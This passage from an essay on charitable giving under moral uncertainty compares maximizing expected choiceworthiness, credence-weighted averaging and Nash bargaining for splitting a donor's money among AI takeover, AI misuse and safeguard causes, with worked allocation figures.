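
In the real fund, MEC's share might not go to AI. With the published scores, about 4% credence in the skeptical worldview is enough to make the AI fund's total negative, because of the harm the fund might do on that view. MEC also depends on the unit that the worldviews share. At launch the model gave a year of human life a weight of 1 on every worldview, but by November it gave that weight to a year of disability averted instead. If one worldview values a year of disability averted at 0.8 years of life and another values it at 2, the switch multiplies all the first worldview's scores by 1.25 and halves the second's, although the values in each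 worldview are unchanged. The switch wouldn't affect a credence-weighted split or a Nash bargain, but it could change MEC's allocation.

Averaging can also undo the gains from bargaining. The donor's averaged allocation would save about 14,100 present lives and 4.24 × 10⁹ future ones. If she gave $30 million to misuse and $70 million to the safeguard, she would save 15,800 present lives and 4.26 × 10⁹ future ones, which is better on both of her moral views. The average is worse because it spends heavily on both takeover work and misuse work, and the safeguard is a better compromise than combining the two.

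She could fix this by treating the average as a fallback and bargaining from there on behalf of each view. Any plan that gave between about $1 million and $30 million to misuse and the rest to the safeguard would be acceptable on both views. The Cross-Cause Fund has no final bargaining step. How much it loses as a result depends on whether some fund is a good second choice for many worldviews. Biosecurity might be one, since pandemic defenses also protect people alive today.

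The deeper difficulty is that a weighted average is itself a method. It splits the money by credence, but among methods instead of moral views. Someone unsure about methods could instead follow the one she finds most credible, which is bargaining, and give $62 million to misuse and $38 million to the safeguard. Or she could apply MEC to the methods, which would give takeover everything again if she measured the stakes in lives. If she has 50% credence in averaging, 25% in following her favorite method and 25% in MEC, averaging once more gives misuse $41 million, the safeguard $19 million and takeover $40 million. Takeover gains $10 million because she considered her uncertainty one level higher, although she has learned nothing about AI or ethics.

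The 50% limit does not stop this regress, and its effect depends on how someone counts methods. Nash bargaining gives the safeguard $38 million with one fallback point and $64 million with another. If these count as two methods, Nash bargaining could have all the credence without breaking the limit.

The fund has to stop averaging somewhere, and one round has practical advantages. A small change in a credence moves a little money instead of the whole budget, and if one method is badly mistaken, it will have affected only a minority of the money. Rethink Priorities does not claim to know the exact right split and says that many nearby ones are probably just as defensible. This is a reasonable case for averaging as insurance against a bad method, but it does not help the donor decide whether to give MEC 25% or 35% of her credence.
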